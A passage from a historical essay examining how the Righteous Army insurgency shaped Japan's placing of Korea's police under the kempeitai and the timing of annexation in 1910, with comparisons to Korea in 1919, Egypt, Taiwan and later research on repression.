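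He had expanded the force to catch rebels, and the war had given him a good argument for stationing it in small posts. He now argued that the posts should remain after the bands had gone, since people might rebel again. His letter also listed other work that soldiers already living in a district could do there. They could collect taxes, promote settlement from Japan, encourage new businesses and enforce new laws, which would make them the local government.

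Akashi also had ambitious plans for Japanese settlement. Japan was preparing to establish the Tōyō Takushoku (Oriental Development Company), founded in December 1908 to develop land in Korea and bring in Japanese settlers. In a letter that spring to Tachibana Shōichirō, an officer at the war ministry, Akashi wrote that the company should "quietly penetrate the villages". He wanted kempei to advise it on immigration, sit on its council, handle its security and take the lead in acquiring land.

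Akashi and Tachibana had been cadets together, so this may have been partly boasting to an old friend. But Itō had a very different idea of the company, and in January had recommended including influential Koreans to avoid antagonising the population. He was still trying to govern through Koreans, while Akashi wanted his own men to govern directly.

Other officers also considered permanent changes. Muta, the garrison's chief of staff, wrote in June 1908 that lasting peace would require reforming the administration and police after the resistance ended. He was less specific than Akashi about who should do this.

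Akashi planned to put soldiers in charge of the police, but the idea of using police for ordinary administration was older than his plan. In June 1905 Maruyama, the Japanese police adviser, told his officers that they would have to go beyond their usual work to help govern the provinces. The civil police later complained of having too many duties, which included forestry, public works, weights and measures, schools, tax collection and delivering court orders. Koreans might therefore have lived under a very intrusive police force even without the insurgency.

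By the summer of 1910, the kempeitai was preparing its men for a wider role. It told newly arrived officers that it was "grossly mistaken" to think their only duty was to subdue insurgents, and that they should also promote industry and help Japanese businessmen. In June its headquarters produced a pamphlet on Korean society, with sections on kinship, religion and farmland. Around the time of annexation, kempei had almost thirty kinds of work, most of which had little to do with armed rebels, including improving roads, explaining taxes and promoting the Japanese language.

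### The merger of June 1910

The kempeitai gained command of the entire police force only when the insurgency was nearly over. By the spring of 1910, recorded clashes had fallen to about a tenth of their 1908 peak, so it is hard to explain the merger as a response to the fighting alone.

Akashi had resigned as head of the kempeitai in July 1909 but remained the garrison's chief of staff. In January 1910 he wrote to Terauchi that keeping order would require even greater care from then on. But he argued mainly that the kempeitai and civil police did the same work in the same places, which wasted money and caused rivalry between their men. He proposed putting both forces under the garrison commander.

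Some Japanese officials objected. Sone Arasuke, who had replaced Itō as resident general in June 1909, accepted that he needed more kempei to fight the insurgents but did not want to keep them permanently. That December he told newspapers that harsh military rule should be strictly temporary and might provoke new trouble. Matsui and others in the civil police studied British rule in Egypt and argued in a February 1910 report that Britain had made a serious mistake there by placing the police under military command and separating them from local government. Terauchi, who became resident general on 30 May, rejected this advice.

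At Terauchi's request, his legal adviser Akiyama Masanosuke had drafted an opinion on annexation that month. Akiyama recommended giving the head of the kempeitai command of both forces "at least until public order is restored". This was private advice to a man who already favoured the army's position, so Akiyama is unlikely to have mentioned order only to impress foreign governments. He probably regarded disorder as a real concern, though he treated it as temporary.

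Akashi returned in mid-June to command the kempeitai, bringing the necessary documents from Tokyo. On 24 June the acting Korean prime minister, Pak Chesun, signed a memorandum entrusting police affairs to Japan until Korea's police system was "deemed complete". Japan could decide when that condition was met, as it could with the 1905 promise to end the protectorate once Korea had gained national strength. Japan also asked Korea to keep paying for the police for the time being. Japan annexed Korea two months later, leaving no Korean government to take back control of the police.

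At the end of June, an imperial ordinance put the commander of the kempeitai in charge of the police headquarters in Seoul and made his unit commanders the police chiefs in the provinces. According to *統監府・朝鮮総督府の組織変遷について*, a study in the journal of Japan's National Archives, the same ordinance abolished the Residency-General's separate judicial police, which Japan had created only in October 1909.

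All thirteen Japanese civilians who had run the provincial police lost their posts. Six of the officers who replaced them came from other branches of the army, four from the kempeitai in Japan and only three from the kempeitai in Korea. Some of the men from the army may have fought the insurgents, but the posts evidently did not require experience of fighting them in the kempeitai. Most senior Japanese officials elsewhere in the administration kept their jobs after annexation, so the change in the police was unusually drastic.

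Terauchi also brought in 1,000 more kempei between June and August, 300 of them for Seoul. An English translation of a document attributed to him describes a network with one post for every 14 square kilometres. This cannot be right, because Korea covers about 220,000 square kilometres and would have needed nearly 16,000 posts, more than the number of police. The original figure was probably 14 square *ri*, a Japanese unit of about 15 square kilometres. That would give roughly 1,000 posts, close to the combined number of kempeitai and civil police posts. The network was dense, but still far from Akashi's goal of men in every village.

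The kempeitai's own history describes the takeover and merger as prerequisites for annexation, which is probably the best explanation of the timing. Terauchi wanted one reliable police force before he abolished the Korean state. He still worried about insurgents, and partly because of them the garrison concentrated troops in three central provinces in June and July. But he was mainly preparing for how Koreans might react to news of the annexation, rather than for another war like that of 1908.

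The historian Unno Fukuju suggests another explanation, that Terauchi and Akashi hurried because they feared the Japanese government would not allow a military police system once conditions had returned to normal. If so, they were using the last of the emergency to obtain something they could not justify later. But Katsura Tarō, the prime minister, also wanted a single command, and Terauchi himself was war minister, so it is not clear who in the government could have stopped them.

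### What the army wanted in 1904

The strongest evidence that keeping order was a pretext is a proposal made on 17 February 1904, about a week after the war with Russia began. Japan's military attaché in Seoul, Ijichi Kōsuke, proposed a "Government General" for Korea, run by a general who would control the country's diplomacy, army, transport and internal affairs. Japan set up a government much like this in 1910.

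Saitō Rikisaburō, the garrison's first chief of staff, wrote a more detailed paper early in 1904. He wanted to gradually weaken the Korean army and station a Japanese company in every province to support Japanese people working or living there. Under his plan, the army headquarters in Seoul would be the head office for managing the colony. Japanese troops would defend Korea against other powers, especially Russia, and keep order so that colonisation could continue. In August he wrote to Nagaoka Gaishi, the army's vice chief of staff, that civil officials could not fully control Korea and that only coercion would work there.

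These proposals came more than three years before the Korean army was disbanded, so senior officers did not get the idea of military rule from the Righteous Army. In May 1904 the Japanese cabinet also decided that it would need to keep a considerable number of troops in Korea after the war. The Korean historian Yun Pyŏngsŏk thinks Saitō's paper influenced this decision. It had no provision for the auxiliaries or for combining the two police forces, both of which came later.

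The December 1905 ordinance that established the Residency-General was broad enough to allow much of what followed. Besides the power to use troops, it gave the resident-general authority to supervise "various" government affairs, without a clear limit. The National Archives study describes how the privy councillor Ōtori Keisuke asked Itō whether this included Korea's internal administration. Itō declined to explain, saying that the question involved major policy and that the scope was difficult to limit at present. Ōtori replied that it was probably better to leave it undefined.

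Still, Japan had not adopted the whole of Saitō's plan by 1907, and the army's plan for direct military rule was losing ground when the insurgency began. Itō had cut the kempeitai and softened martial law, and Japan was reducing the garrison. In March 1906, Itō told Korean ministers that he wanted to use soldiers mainly for defence and police as much as possible for public order.

The charge that the insurgency was a pretext is therefore fair to what the army wanted, but it does not explain why the army got its way after 1907. The insurgency gave Itō a practical reason to accept forces and powers that he had resisted a year earlier. Itō was already gaining control of the Korean police through advisers, so the insurgency probably did not determine whether Japan would control them, but it did much to put soldiers rather than civilians in command.

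Japan also increased its control for reasons unrelated to the insurgency. In July 1909, while the fighting continued, it took over Korea's courts and prisons, largely because it wanted the Western powers to give up their consular courts in Korea.

### Reforms that the insurgency delayed

The fighting also held back some of the changes Itō wanted. On 29 November 1907 he told Korean ministers that significant changes to local government, such as merging counties, would be impossible until the country was calm. Other evidence supports this explanation, and it was embarrassing for him to admit that rebels were preventing reform, though it may have been partly an excuse for slow progress.

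The insurgents had also helped stall his system of township heads, and in April 1908 he acknowledged that improving it would do little in the short term to suppress the bands. Japanese officers complained that more and more Koreans were refusing to become county magistrates, which made it harder to get local help for military operations.

Resistance delayed Itō's civil reforms and prevented Japan from carrying out some of its original plans, but it did not necessarily leave villagers with more freedom. Where Itō could not find Koreans to govern through, the kempeitai could send its own men, so the resistance strengthened Akashi's case for direct rule.

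### The declaration of 29 August 1910

Japan also publicly cited disorder as a reason for annexation. In its *Declarations as to the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910; English text in "The World and Japan" Database), Japan told ten foreign governments that, despite more than four years of reform, Korea's system of government had "not proved entirely equal to the duty of preserving public order and tranquillity". It added that "a spirit of suspicion and misgiving" dominated the country, and concluded that fundamental change was essential.

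The careful phrase "not entirely equal" implies that the government had kept some order. Japan did not mention the insurgents, either as rebels or as rioters. Mentioning them might have raised awkward questions about why it had needed about two divisions to control a country it was supposedly helping. It also did not explain whom Koreans suspected or why, though many plainly distrusted Japan.

Japan's annexation declaration criticized Korea's "existing system of government," but by August 1910 Japan controlled the country's police, courts, prisons, legislation and important appointments. If that system had failed to keep order, Japan was responsible for much of the failure. The same sentence of the declaration acknowledged that the Japanese and Korean governments had carried out the reforms together.

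Disorder had also passed its peak, and clashes had become rare by then. The claim that the government could not keep order would have been much more convincing in the spring of 1908. Japan could reasonably fear renewed fighting, but it wrote as though the protectorate had failed at a time when its forces had almost won.

Japan seems to have chosen this explanation for the ten governments that had treaties with Korea or enjoyed similar privileges there. Annexation would end those treaties, so Japan promised to protect foreigners' legally acquired rights and keep existing customs duties for ten years. In a separate declaration to fourteen other governments, it announced the annexation without giving a reason.

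The treaty that Terauchi and Yi Wan-yong signed on 22 August did not mention disorder either. In the English text of "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Regarding the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910), the two emperors wanted to promote the "common weal" and secure permanent peace in the Far East. The only hints of the recent war are Japan's promises to protect Koreans who obeyed the law and to employ qualified people who accepted the new government loyally. The treaty presented Korea as giving up its sovereignty willingly, and discussing an insurgency would have undermined that.

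A month later Katsura defended the new Government-General before the Privy Council in Tokyo. When a councillor questioned its size and cost, he said that it was necessary for the transition after annexation and that Japan might reduce it once Korea became more like Japan. He also said that only a general or admiral should be governor-general, because military and civil affairs were closely connected. The elder statesman Matsukata Masayoshi objected that Itō and Sone had both been civilians, but only one other councillor supported him.

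Japan stopped requiring a military governor in 1919, after huge protests for Korean independence, but it never appointed a civilian. JACAR explains that Japan also abolished the kempeitai-led police system after those protests. Akiyama had recommended the system at least until Japan restored order, and it lasted nine years.

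## Did the insurgency hasten annexation or delay it?

When the insurgency began in 1907, Japan's leaders had not yet agreed to annex Korea. That July, elder statesmen and ministers met in Tokyo to decide how to respond to Kojong's mission to The Hague. Field Marshal Yamagata and Terauchi, the war minister, both wanted firmer control of Korea, but they recommended a signed agreement and Japanese officials in the main government posts, which would leave the Korean state in place. By the end of 1909 both men were impatient for annexation.

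Japanese legal scholars had also disagreed about where the protectorate was heading. *Controversy on protectorate* (Nishi, Toyoda and colleagues, 2022) dates the dispute to 1906. Ariga Nagao, an established authority on international law, argued that Japan had a moral duty to make Korea rich and strong enough to exercise its own sovereignty. His younger rival Tachi Sakutarō replied that Korea's legal status as a protectorate did not limit Japan's future policy, even if that policy was annexation.

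The insurgency was the biggest change inside Korea between 1907 and 1909. It may have hastened annexation by discrediting Itō, the leading advocate of absorbing Korea slowly through its existing government. It may also have delayed annexation by making it dangerous, or it may have had little effect because Japan would have annexed Korea anyway.

### Itō loses interest

Most Japanese historians think Itō wanted an effective Korean government under Japanese supervision and opposed immediate annexation because it would be enormously expensive. Nishi and colleagues cite Moriyama Shigenori, Unno Fukuju and Ogawara Hiroyuki for this view, which Korean historians generally do not share. Ogawara argues that from at least 1907 Itō was planning a union of the two countries in which Korea would keep some self-government.

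Moriyama also writes that Itō and other Japanese leaders regarded annexation as *kyūkyoku no mokuhyō*, which normally means "ultimate goal". On that reading, Itō differed from the annexationists mainly about timing. Lone (1991), in *The Japanese Annexation of Korea 1910*, translates the phrase as "an extreme goal", which makes annexation sound like a last resort. Itō's conduct in 1909 fits "ultimate goal" better.

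Itō's policy needed Korean cooperation. Lone argues that Japan was trying to copy Britain's discreet civilian control of Egypt and had to win Koreans over with quick, visible improvements. Otherwise it would need a large and expensive army and police force. By the summer of 1908 Japan needed both anyway, so the protectorate was no longer a cheap alternative to annexation. This must have weakened one of the best arguments for Itō's policy.

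In April 1908 a Nagasaki newspaper reported that Itō was preparing to "flee" his post because Koreans had no confidence in their cabinet and Hasegawa's military faction was hostile to him. In July Itō told Hasegawa that he had decided to resign and hand over to Sone, then the vice resident general. He spent more than eight of his last twelve months in office away from Korea, but he does not seem to have used that time to defend his policy in Tokyo. Hara Takashi, a leading party politician whom Itō had contacted on his previous visit home, noted in March 1909 that the two had just met for the first time in a long while.

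Moriyama, Lone, the American historian Peter Duus and the Korean historian Kang Ch'angsŏk all connect Itō's loss of interest with Korean resistance. The timing supports them, because Itō told Hasegawa of his decision immediately after the quarter with the most recorded clashes. But armed bands were only part of the resistance he faced, and he also had to deal with quarrelling Korean ministers and with the Ilchinhoe, which wanted him replaced. Matsuda Toshihiko, a historian of the colonial police, suggests that Akashi's plans for governing the villages through the kempeitai also discouraged him.

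Japanese critics attacked Itō too. In December 1908 the *Keijō Shimbun*, a Japanese newspaper in Seoul, complained that new arrivals saw no difference between a protectorate and a colony, and called for resolute action to bring stability. According to Lone, Ōtake Kan'ichi, a member of the Japanese parliament, attacked Itō for two hours early in 1909. Sone suspected one of their own officials, Kiuchi Jūshirō, of supplying the material for the attack.

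Some of these troubles came from the war. Settlers were more likely to demand resolute action while insurgents threatened the roads and railways, and Akashi would have had a much smaller force without the fighting. The insurgency was probably the main reason Itō gave up, but it is hard to separate from the wider failure to persuade Koreans that Japanese rule benefited them.

### The decisions of 1909

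In April 1909 Prime Minister Katsura Tarō and Foreign Minister Komura Jutarō presented Itō with a policy paper under which Japan would annex Korea "at the appropriate time". Itō agreed. He resigned in June, and the cabinet adopted the policy in July. Until annexation, Japan would strengthen its control, station the troops it needed for defence and public order, and send as many more kempei and police as it could.

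| Date | Event | Recorded clashes in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July 1908 | Itō tells Hasegawa that he will resign | 369 |
| April 1909 | Itō agrees to annexation at a suitable time | 343 |
| July 1909 | The cabinet adopts the policy | 213 |
| December 1909 | Sone publicly opposes haste | 92 |
| May 1910 | Terauchi becomes resident general | 50 |
| August 1910 | Japan annexes Korea | 24 |

The cabinet decided on annexation more than three months before An Chunggŭn killed Itō, so the killing cannot have caused the decision. Some Japanese scholars argue that the annexationists moved faster once Itō was dead, but this could explain only when annexation took place.

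It is uncertain whether even Itō's killing hastened annexation. In about November 1909, shortly after it, Katsura began pressing Sone to return to Japan. But in early December he was still willing to let Sone reject the Ilchinhoe's petition for union, so Itō's death had not convinced him that annexation was urgent. His death may have mattered more because it left Sone without his patron.

Military failure also does not explain the cabinet's decision to annex Korea. Clashes had become much less frequent since the spring of 1908, although they increased again in the spring of 1909 and the south-west remained a serious problem. Itō seems to have concluded that his policy had failed to win Koreans over, not that Japan could not defeat the insurgents.

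By assenting, Itō clearly accepted that Japan would annex Korea and that the government in Tokyo would make this its official policy, so gradualists could then argue only about the date. Matsuda treats his assent as a change from gradual to rapid annexation. This may go too far, because the policy paper set no date and Itō reportedly still wanted to wait several years.

### Did the war delay annexation?

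When Itō resigned, he, Katsura and Sone reportedly agreed in secret to wait and see how conditions in Korea, relations with the Western powers and the situation in Japan developed over the next seven or eight years. If Katsura had kept to this agreement, Japan would probably not have annexed Korea before 1916.

The evidence for this agreement is a history published in 1930 by the Kokuryūkai, a Japanese nationalist society whose members had campaigned for annexation. They had an obvious reason to portray Katsura as slow to act and people like themselves as having hurried him along. But Sone also seems to have expected more time. On 23 December 1909 he asked his son why he had been made Itō's successor if Japan was going to unite with Korea within half a year. Both accounts are late, since the son recorded this only in 1931, but they agree and came from opposite sides of the dispute.

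A wish to delay annexation does not prove that the insurgency was the reason. The best evidence that it was comes from a report that Cockburn, the British consul general, sent to London in June 1908. Lone cites it for Itō's account of warning Tokyo that the whole Ilchinhoe would join other Koreans in determined resistance if anyone proposed annexation. Itō was talking to a foreign official and had reason to present himself as a moderate, and he was wrong about the Ilchinhoe. But he was using the danger of more fighting as an argument against annexation.

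Sone made a similar argument after the Ilchinhoe's petition of 4 December 1909 exposed his disagreement with Tokyo. He feared that the petition would provoke a rising led by the Taehan Hyŏphoe, a large nationalist association, and other opponents of the Ilchinhoe. On 14 December several Japanese newspapers printed his view that policy did not need to change for the time being. He also warned that harsh military rule could leave Japan with a "permanent enemy".

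Sone told his son that Japan should unite with Korea, but only once Koreans consciously accepted assimilation. He thought Korea was different from Taiwan, which Japan had taken in 1895, and said that anyone could carry out a military unification "just by changing the name on the doorplate".

Matsuda argues that the strength of the resistance was the main reason within Korea and Japan that annexation did not immediately follow the cabinet's decision. Historians more often attribute the delay to diplomacy. Matsuda is probably right about Sone, who had been in Korea through most of the war and knew how stubborn the opposition was. But Sone had little power to delay annexation. When Katsura appointed Sone, Katsura told Yamagata that the government could direct everything from Tokyo.

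Terauchi also worried about violence but drew the opposite conclusion. On 8 December he wrote to Katsura that Sone's caution might lead to bloodshed and make it difficult for Japan to act later. Katsura changed his mind that day and told Sone not to reject the petition. Sone accepted it on 16 December, and in January Tokyo recalled him. The danger of another rising could therefore be a reason to annex Korea either quickly or slowly, depending on whether an official thought time would calm Koreans or give them a chance to organise.

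The fighting may have caused a shorter delay in 1909. The army swept the south-west in September and October, after the cabinet's decision, and abolishing the Korean state while insurgents were still active across a whole province would have been rash. But the Japanese had broken most of the bands there by the end of October, and annexation came ten months later. The war cannot account for much of that time, although fear of a new rising may have made officials prepare more carefully.

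The insurgency also did not delay an annexation that would otherwise have happened in the summer of 1907. Japan had just chosen to govern Korea through the July agreement, and even Yamagata and Terauchi had supported a plan of that kind. The annexationists had not yet won the argument in Tokyo. If they had, Korea might have become a colony that year.

### Was annexation coming anyway?

In the edited collection *One Hundred Years after Japan's Forced Annexation of Korea* (Doh, 2015), the Korean historian Yi Tae-jin argues that leaders from Chōshū had long wanted to annex Korea. This domain in western Japan had helped overthrow the shogun's government in 1868, and its men then held many of the highest posts in the state and army. Several of them had studied in the 1850s under Yoshida Shōin, who taught that Japan should conquer Korea.

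Yi notes that after imposing the protectorate in 1905, Itō sent a messenger to Yoshida's grave to report his success. Terauchi said that the annexation had realised a dream of Hideyoshi, the Japanese ruler who invaded Korea in 1592. This shows how the two men saw their achievements, but it does not explain the disagreements of 1909, because Itō, Sone, Katsura, Yamagata and Terauchi all came from Chōshū. Even if they shared an ambition from the start, they disagreed about how and when to carry it out.

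Babicz, in *Race, Civilization, and National Security*, doubts that Japan followed a straight path to annexation, though he notes that Koreans tend to remember it that way. Very few Japanese in 1876 could have imagined absorbing Korea. In 1890, long before he wanted to annex Korea, Prime Minister Yamagata called it vital to Japan's security. He proposed keeping it out of hostile hands by making it neutral, like Switzerland or Belgium, under a guarantee from Japan and China.

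Fujimura treats annexation as the completion of a process that began with the protocol of February 1904. This is a more convincing starting point than that of Yoshida's school. By then Japan was removing its last serious rival in Korea, and its officers were already proposing a Government-General. But Japanese leaders could still have chosen a long protectorate or the kind of union Ogawara attributes to Itō. The events of 1904 made annexation possible and perhaps likely, but they do not explain why it came in 1910.

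Diplomacy explains some of the timing. Historians often connect the delay after July 1909 with Kando, the Manchurian border region that both China and Korea claimed. Japan feared that the Western powers might use the dispute to intervene. But Japan settled the dispute with China in September 1909, so it cannot explain the remaining eleven months before annexation.

Relations with Russia mattered more after that. Late in 1909 the United States proposed neutral ownership of the railways in Manchuria, where Russia and Japan both had large interests. Both governments opposed the proposal, which drew them closer together and made foreign governments more likely to accept annexation.

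Russia was not yet ready to approve annexation. Lone cites a British report of May 1910 in which the Russian foreign minister, Izvolsky, said that whenever he warned the Japanese envoy, Motono, against it, Motono took on "a bulldog expression" and changed his tone completely. On 4 July Russia and Japan signed a new agreement on Manchuria, and the annexation treaty followed seven weeks later. Katsura's government probably wanted the Russian agreement first, since Japan had fought Russia over Korea only a few years earlier.

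### Terauchi replaces Sone

Politics in Tokyo also affected the date. Katsura first thought Terauchi the best man to succeed Itō, but removing such an important minister from the cabinet would have been difficult. He appointed Sone instead, on Itō's recommendation, and instructed him to follow directions from Tokyo. As vice resident general, Sone had always deferred to Itō, so Katsura probably did not expect him to argue against the government in the newspapers.

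After his recall Sone became seriously ill and never returned to Korea. He still objected from Japan, and his letters to Katsura in January and March 1910 show his concern about the preparations for annexation. Meanwhile the commander of the garrison army effectively acted as resident general, which gave the army a larger part in governing Korea when it had the least fighting to do there.

Two later biographical and nationalist works state that Yamagata, Katsura and Terauchi met on 20 March and decided to dismiss Sone and annex Korea, but neither gives a source. A newspaper report from the same week makes the claim more plausible. According to the report, a group of politicians urged Katsura to replace Sone and reorganise the Residency-General, and he replied that their proposal was more or less in line with his own opinion.

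Terauchi accepted the post on condition that the government act quickly on annexation, and took over on 30 May. That month his legal adviser, Akiyama, had considered whether the Western powers might intervene and concluded that Japan could annex Korea immediately. Terauchi also had a possible replacement for the Korean premier, Yi Wan-yong. Lone notes that in April Song Pyŏngjun, an Ilchinhoe leader and former minister, had repeatedly offered to form a cabinet if Yi caused trouble.

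Hara thought the haste unnecessary. In his diary for 3 May he called gradual assimilation safer and attributed Katsura's hurry entirely to a desire for personal glory. Hara was a political rival and had supported a resolute policy towards Korea during the war with Russia, so his view of Katsura's motives should be treated with some caution. But he was well informed, and he evidently did not believe that disorder in Korea forced the government to act that summer.

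### Whether, when and how Korea was annexed

The insurgency probably made annexation more likely, although it did not give Japanese leaders the idea. Nishi and colleagues write that Korean resistance convinced hardliners that Japan could not govern Korea successfully without annexing it immediately. Some officers had wanted direct rule since 1904 and needed little convincing. The change in Yamagata's and Terauchi's views between 1907 and 1909 is better evidence for the claim, although relations with Russia had also improved in those years.

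The loss of Itō's opposition was more important. If he had continued to insist on a protectorate, Katsura and Terauchi would have found it much harder to abolish it. Sone held similar views but had nothing like Itō's standing. The insurgents helped persuade Itō that his policy had failed, which weakened the person best placed to preserve a Korean government, even one with very little freedom.

Japan might well have annexed Korea even without the insurgency. Itō seems to have agreed readily when Katsura and Komura put the policy to him, and a peaceful country would have been easier to absorb. But officials would have found it harder to argue that the protectorate had failed, and Itō might have stayed long enough to build the union he may have had in mind. On balance, peace would have improved Korea's chances of avoiding annexation, though probably not by much.

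The war's effect on the date of annexation is less certain. It probably brought forward the decision of 1909 by discouraging Itō, then delayed its execution by some months while the army cleared the south-west. On balance, the war more likely hastened annexation than delayed it, since Itō's gradual policy might otherwise have lasted for years. But the figure of seven or eight years comes from a weak source, and even that reported agreement was made with the war in mind. In 1910, Russia's attitude and the choice of Terauchi influenced the date more than the remaining bands could.

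The insurgency most clearly affected how Japan annexed Korea. Because of the war, the kempeitai was large and widespread enough for Terauchi to put it in charge of the police two months before he abolished the Korean state. Itō might also have annexed Korea eventually, but he would probably have relied more on civilian police and on Korean officials who had kept their titles.

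## Does resisting a stronger guardian usually tighten its grip?

The Righteous Army war helped put soldiers in charge of Korea's police and probably made annexation more likely. Nine years after annexation, Koreans resisted on a much larger scale, mostly without weapons, and within six months Japan decided to take policing away from the soldiers. Japan reacted very differently to the two, so the Righteous Army war alone cannot support a general rule that resistance tightens a stronger power's control.

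### March 1919 and the end of kempeitai rule

On 1 March 1919, 29 Korean leaders read out a declaration of independence in central Seoul. Protests spread across the country. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *On the Centennial of the March First Independence Movement of Korea*, more than a million people took part and the protests surprised the Japanese.

By then the kempeitai was running much of everyday life. *The Japanese Military and Regular Police's Placement and Suppression of the March First Independence Movement* (Kim, 2021) reports that about a quarter of its members did ordinary police duties in 1910. By 1918 all but 88 of its 8,066 members did. Koreans complained of forced road work, taxes and sanitary inspections, often enforced by Japanese soldiers or Koreans serving under them. In many districts crowds attacked and destroyed kempeitai posts.

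Japanese forces responded by killing protesters, but the number of dead is very uncertain. Kim repeats the count of the Korean historian Pak Ŭnsik (also spelled Bak Eun-sik), who listed 7,509 killed, 15,961 injured and 46,948 imprisoned between March and May. Monash University's *3.1 Movement* gives the official Japanese estimates of 550 deaths, 1,400 injuries and 14,000 arrests. Pak's count is nearly 14 times the official one for deaths but about three times for prisoners. The official figure for deaths is probably less reliable than the one for arrests, because prisons keep registers but nobody had to record a villager who died at home of a bullet wound. Pak was a nationalist in exile and could not check his figures.

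Even Pak's total is less than half the number of Koreans whom Japanese forces killed in the earlier war, roughly 18,000, although far more people took part in 1919. The number of deaths per participant was therefore much lower in the protests than in the insurgency.

In June officials from Seoul and Tokyo began to discuss reform, and in August Japan announced the end of the kempeitai's police role. Mizuno Rentarō, the new head of the civil administration, brought in officials from Japan's Home Ministry and expanded the civil police faster than any police force in the colony had grown before. The force stayed at roughly its new size until Japan went to war with China in 1937. The government also allowed Korean-language newspapers from 1920, under censorship. Koreans gained some room to speak and organise, but more policemen were watching them.

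Lai (2025), in *Norm contestation and framing strategies*, gives foreign opinion much of the credit for the change. Japan wanted a clause on racial equality at the Paris Peace Conference, which made its violence in Korea embarrassing. American and British diplomats raised concerns, and Japanese intellectuals such as Yoshino Sakuzō openly criticised the government. This pressure was real, but Japan no longer needed votes in Paris by the time it acted. The conference had rejected its clause in April, and the powers had signed the treaty with Germany in June, two months before the reform.

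Politics in Tokyo explains more of it. Army leaders had wanted to spend less on the kempeitai for some time, and senior civilians in the colonial government disliked working beside it. Hara Takashi, who in 1910 had thought gradual assimilation safer than quick annexation, became prime minister in 1918 and wanted the political parties to have more say in the colonies. The 1919 protests brought these groups together. Garrison officers had already had a plan for Korea's police when the insurgency made it attractive in 1907, but in 1919 the people with a plan ready were mostly civilians.

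The garrison army asked for reinforcements. Park (2020), in *Debates over Military Use of Koreans before and after the March First Independence Movement*, finds that it wanted them both to strengthen its control and to prepare for taking Koreans into the army, and that the army's leaders in Tokyo were consistently reluctant. So the protests led to demands for a tighter military hold, but the officers making these demands had less support than Akashi had.

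### Egypt, 1919–1922

Egypt is the closest parallel outside the Japanese empire, because it was also a protectorate. Britain had occupied it since 1882 and declared a protectorate in December 1914. During the First World War, Britain took Egyptian labourers, animals and crops for its armies. After the armistice, the politician Saad Zaghlul asked to go to London and Paris to argue for independence. The British refused, and on 8 March 1919 they arrested him and sent him to Malta.

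Students, lawyers, transport workers and eventually civil servants went on strike. In the countryside people tore up railway lines and cut telegraph wires, and a crowd killed eight British soldiers and officials on a train. British troops responded with aircraft, armoured trains and punitive columns, and by the summer about 800 Egyptians were dead. But General Edmund Allenby, whom London had sent to restore order, had Zaghlul released within weeks.

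Britain then spent almost three years looking for Egyptians who would sign a treaty on its terms. Egyptians boycotted a mission under Lord Milner, which concluded that the protectorate could not continue in its existing form. In December 1921 the British deported Zaghlul again, and no prominent Egyptian would form a government unless Britain first gave up the protectorate. Allenby went to London and threatened to resign. On 28 February 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent, but kept control of the security of its imperial communications, the defence of Egypt, the protection of foreigners and minorities, and the Sudan.

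British troops stayed, so Egypt was far from independent. Still, it recovered its foreign ministry and soon had a constitution and an elected parliament. Korea lost control of its foreign relations in 1905 and the rest of its sovereignty by 1910.

The gains were not secure. In November 1924 Egyptian assassins killed Sir Lee Stack, the British commander of the Egyptian army and governor-general of the Sudan. Allenby, the high commissioner under whom mass protest had brought a concession, responded to the killing by demanding a fine of £500,000 and the withdrawal of Egyptian troops from the Sudan. Zaghlul, by then prime minister, resigned.

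### Taiwan after 1895

China ceded Taiwan to Japan in 1895, and Japanese troops had to fight for it. Park reports that Japan lost more than 10,000 soldiers to local resistance and disease between May 1895 and March 1896. *Anticolonialism, East Asia and the Pacific* reports thousands of deaths on both sides and adds that a small guerrilla force lasted in the mountains for another thirty years.

According to *Imperial Gateway*, Japan set up a Government-General under generals and admirals with complete military and civil authority, partly to suppress armed resistance. But Japan might well have appointed a military governor anyway, because it had just acquired the island outright and had no local government to work through.

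The armed rising in Taiwan ended with fewer soldiers and a civilian police force, whereas the one in Korea ended with soldiers commanding the police. From 1898 Taiwan's civil administrator, Gotō Shinpei, transferred policing from the army to a civil police force, which he combined with an old Chinese system of household groups whose members answered for one another's offences. Japan offered surrender terms to guerrilla leaders and killed many who did not accept them, along with some who did. As the fighting died down, the army cut its garrison from three mixed brigades to two in 1902, and to two infantry regiments in 1907.

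Later opposition in Taiwan was mostly peaceful. From the early 1920s, Taiwanese elites petitioned the Japanese parliament year after year for an assembly of their own. Lai describes support from liberal Japanese politicians and professors, but the government never granted the request, and the police detained some of the organisers. The political scientists Chu and Lin see a gradual shift from heavy coercion to winning over selected local leaders, and then to limited elections in 1935.

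Lai argues that the movements in Korea and Taiwan together moved Japan towards a more conciliatory policy. It is doubtful that the Taiwanese movement contributed at first, because Hara sent the island its first civilian governor-general in October 1919, before the petitions had begun. The Korean movement may have been partly responsible for that change.

### Why Koreans resisted more than Taiwanese did

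Hechter, Matesan and Hale (2009), in *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea*, ask why Japan met more nationalist resistance in one colony than in the other. They explain resistance by the supply of people willing to act and the demand for self-rule. The supply should rise when the ruler strips local elites of their authority and gives them little reason to collaborate, while the demand should fall when foreign government is fair and effective. Comparing the two colonies up to 1945, they conclude that resistance is greatest in the earliest phase of an occupation, and weaker where elites have more opportunities and where government is fairer.

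This fits much of the Korean evidence. Japan dismissed soldiers, county clerks and governors within a few years, and some of the soldiers and clerks joined the insurgents. In Naju, where the clerks' families kept their local position, the families tried to stay on good terms with both sides.

Two colonies are a small sample, however, and they differed in other ways. Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been a Chinese province. Lai calls this the straightforward explanation, though she thinks it leaves out how activists argued their case. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a government that faces little resistance can more easily be fair, while one that expects an ambush will put soldiers in the villages. Hechter and his colleagues explain why people resist, but they do not measure what the ruler does to them afterwards.

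### Does repression stop rebellion or feed it?

How tightly a ruler controls people after a rising depends partly on whether violence works. If burning villages only creates more rebels, a sensible ruler will eventually try something else. Most scholars used to think that indiscriminate violence, which harms people whether or not they have rebelled, creates more rebels. McKenzie thought so too when he wrote about the villages around Chech'ŏn.

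Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, tested the idea in Chechnya, where Russia fought separatist and Islamist insurgents. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian gunners at two bases shelled villages more or less at random. Gunners at one base followed a doctrine of firing at irregular times to make movement dangerous, and many at the other were drunk. The randomness was useful for research because it meant the army had not simply picked the most rebellious villages.

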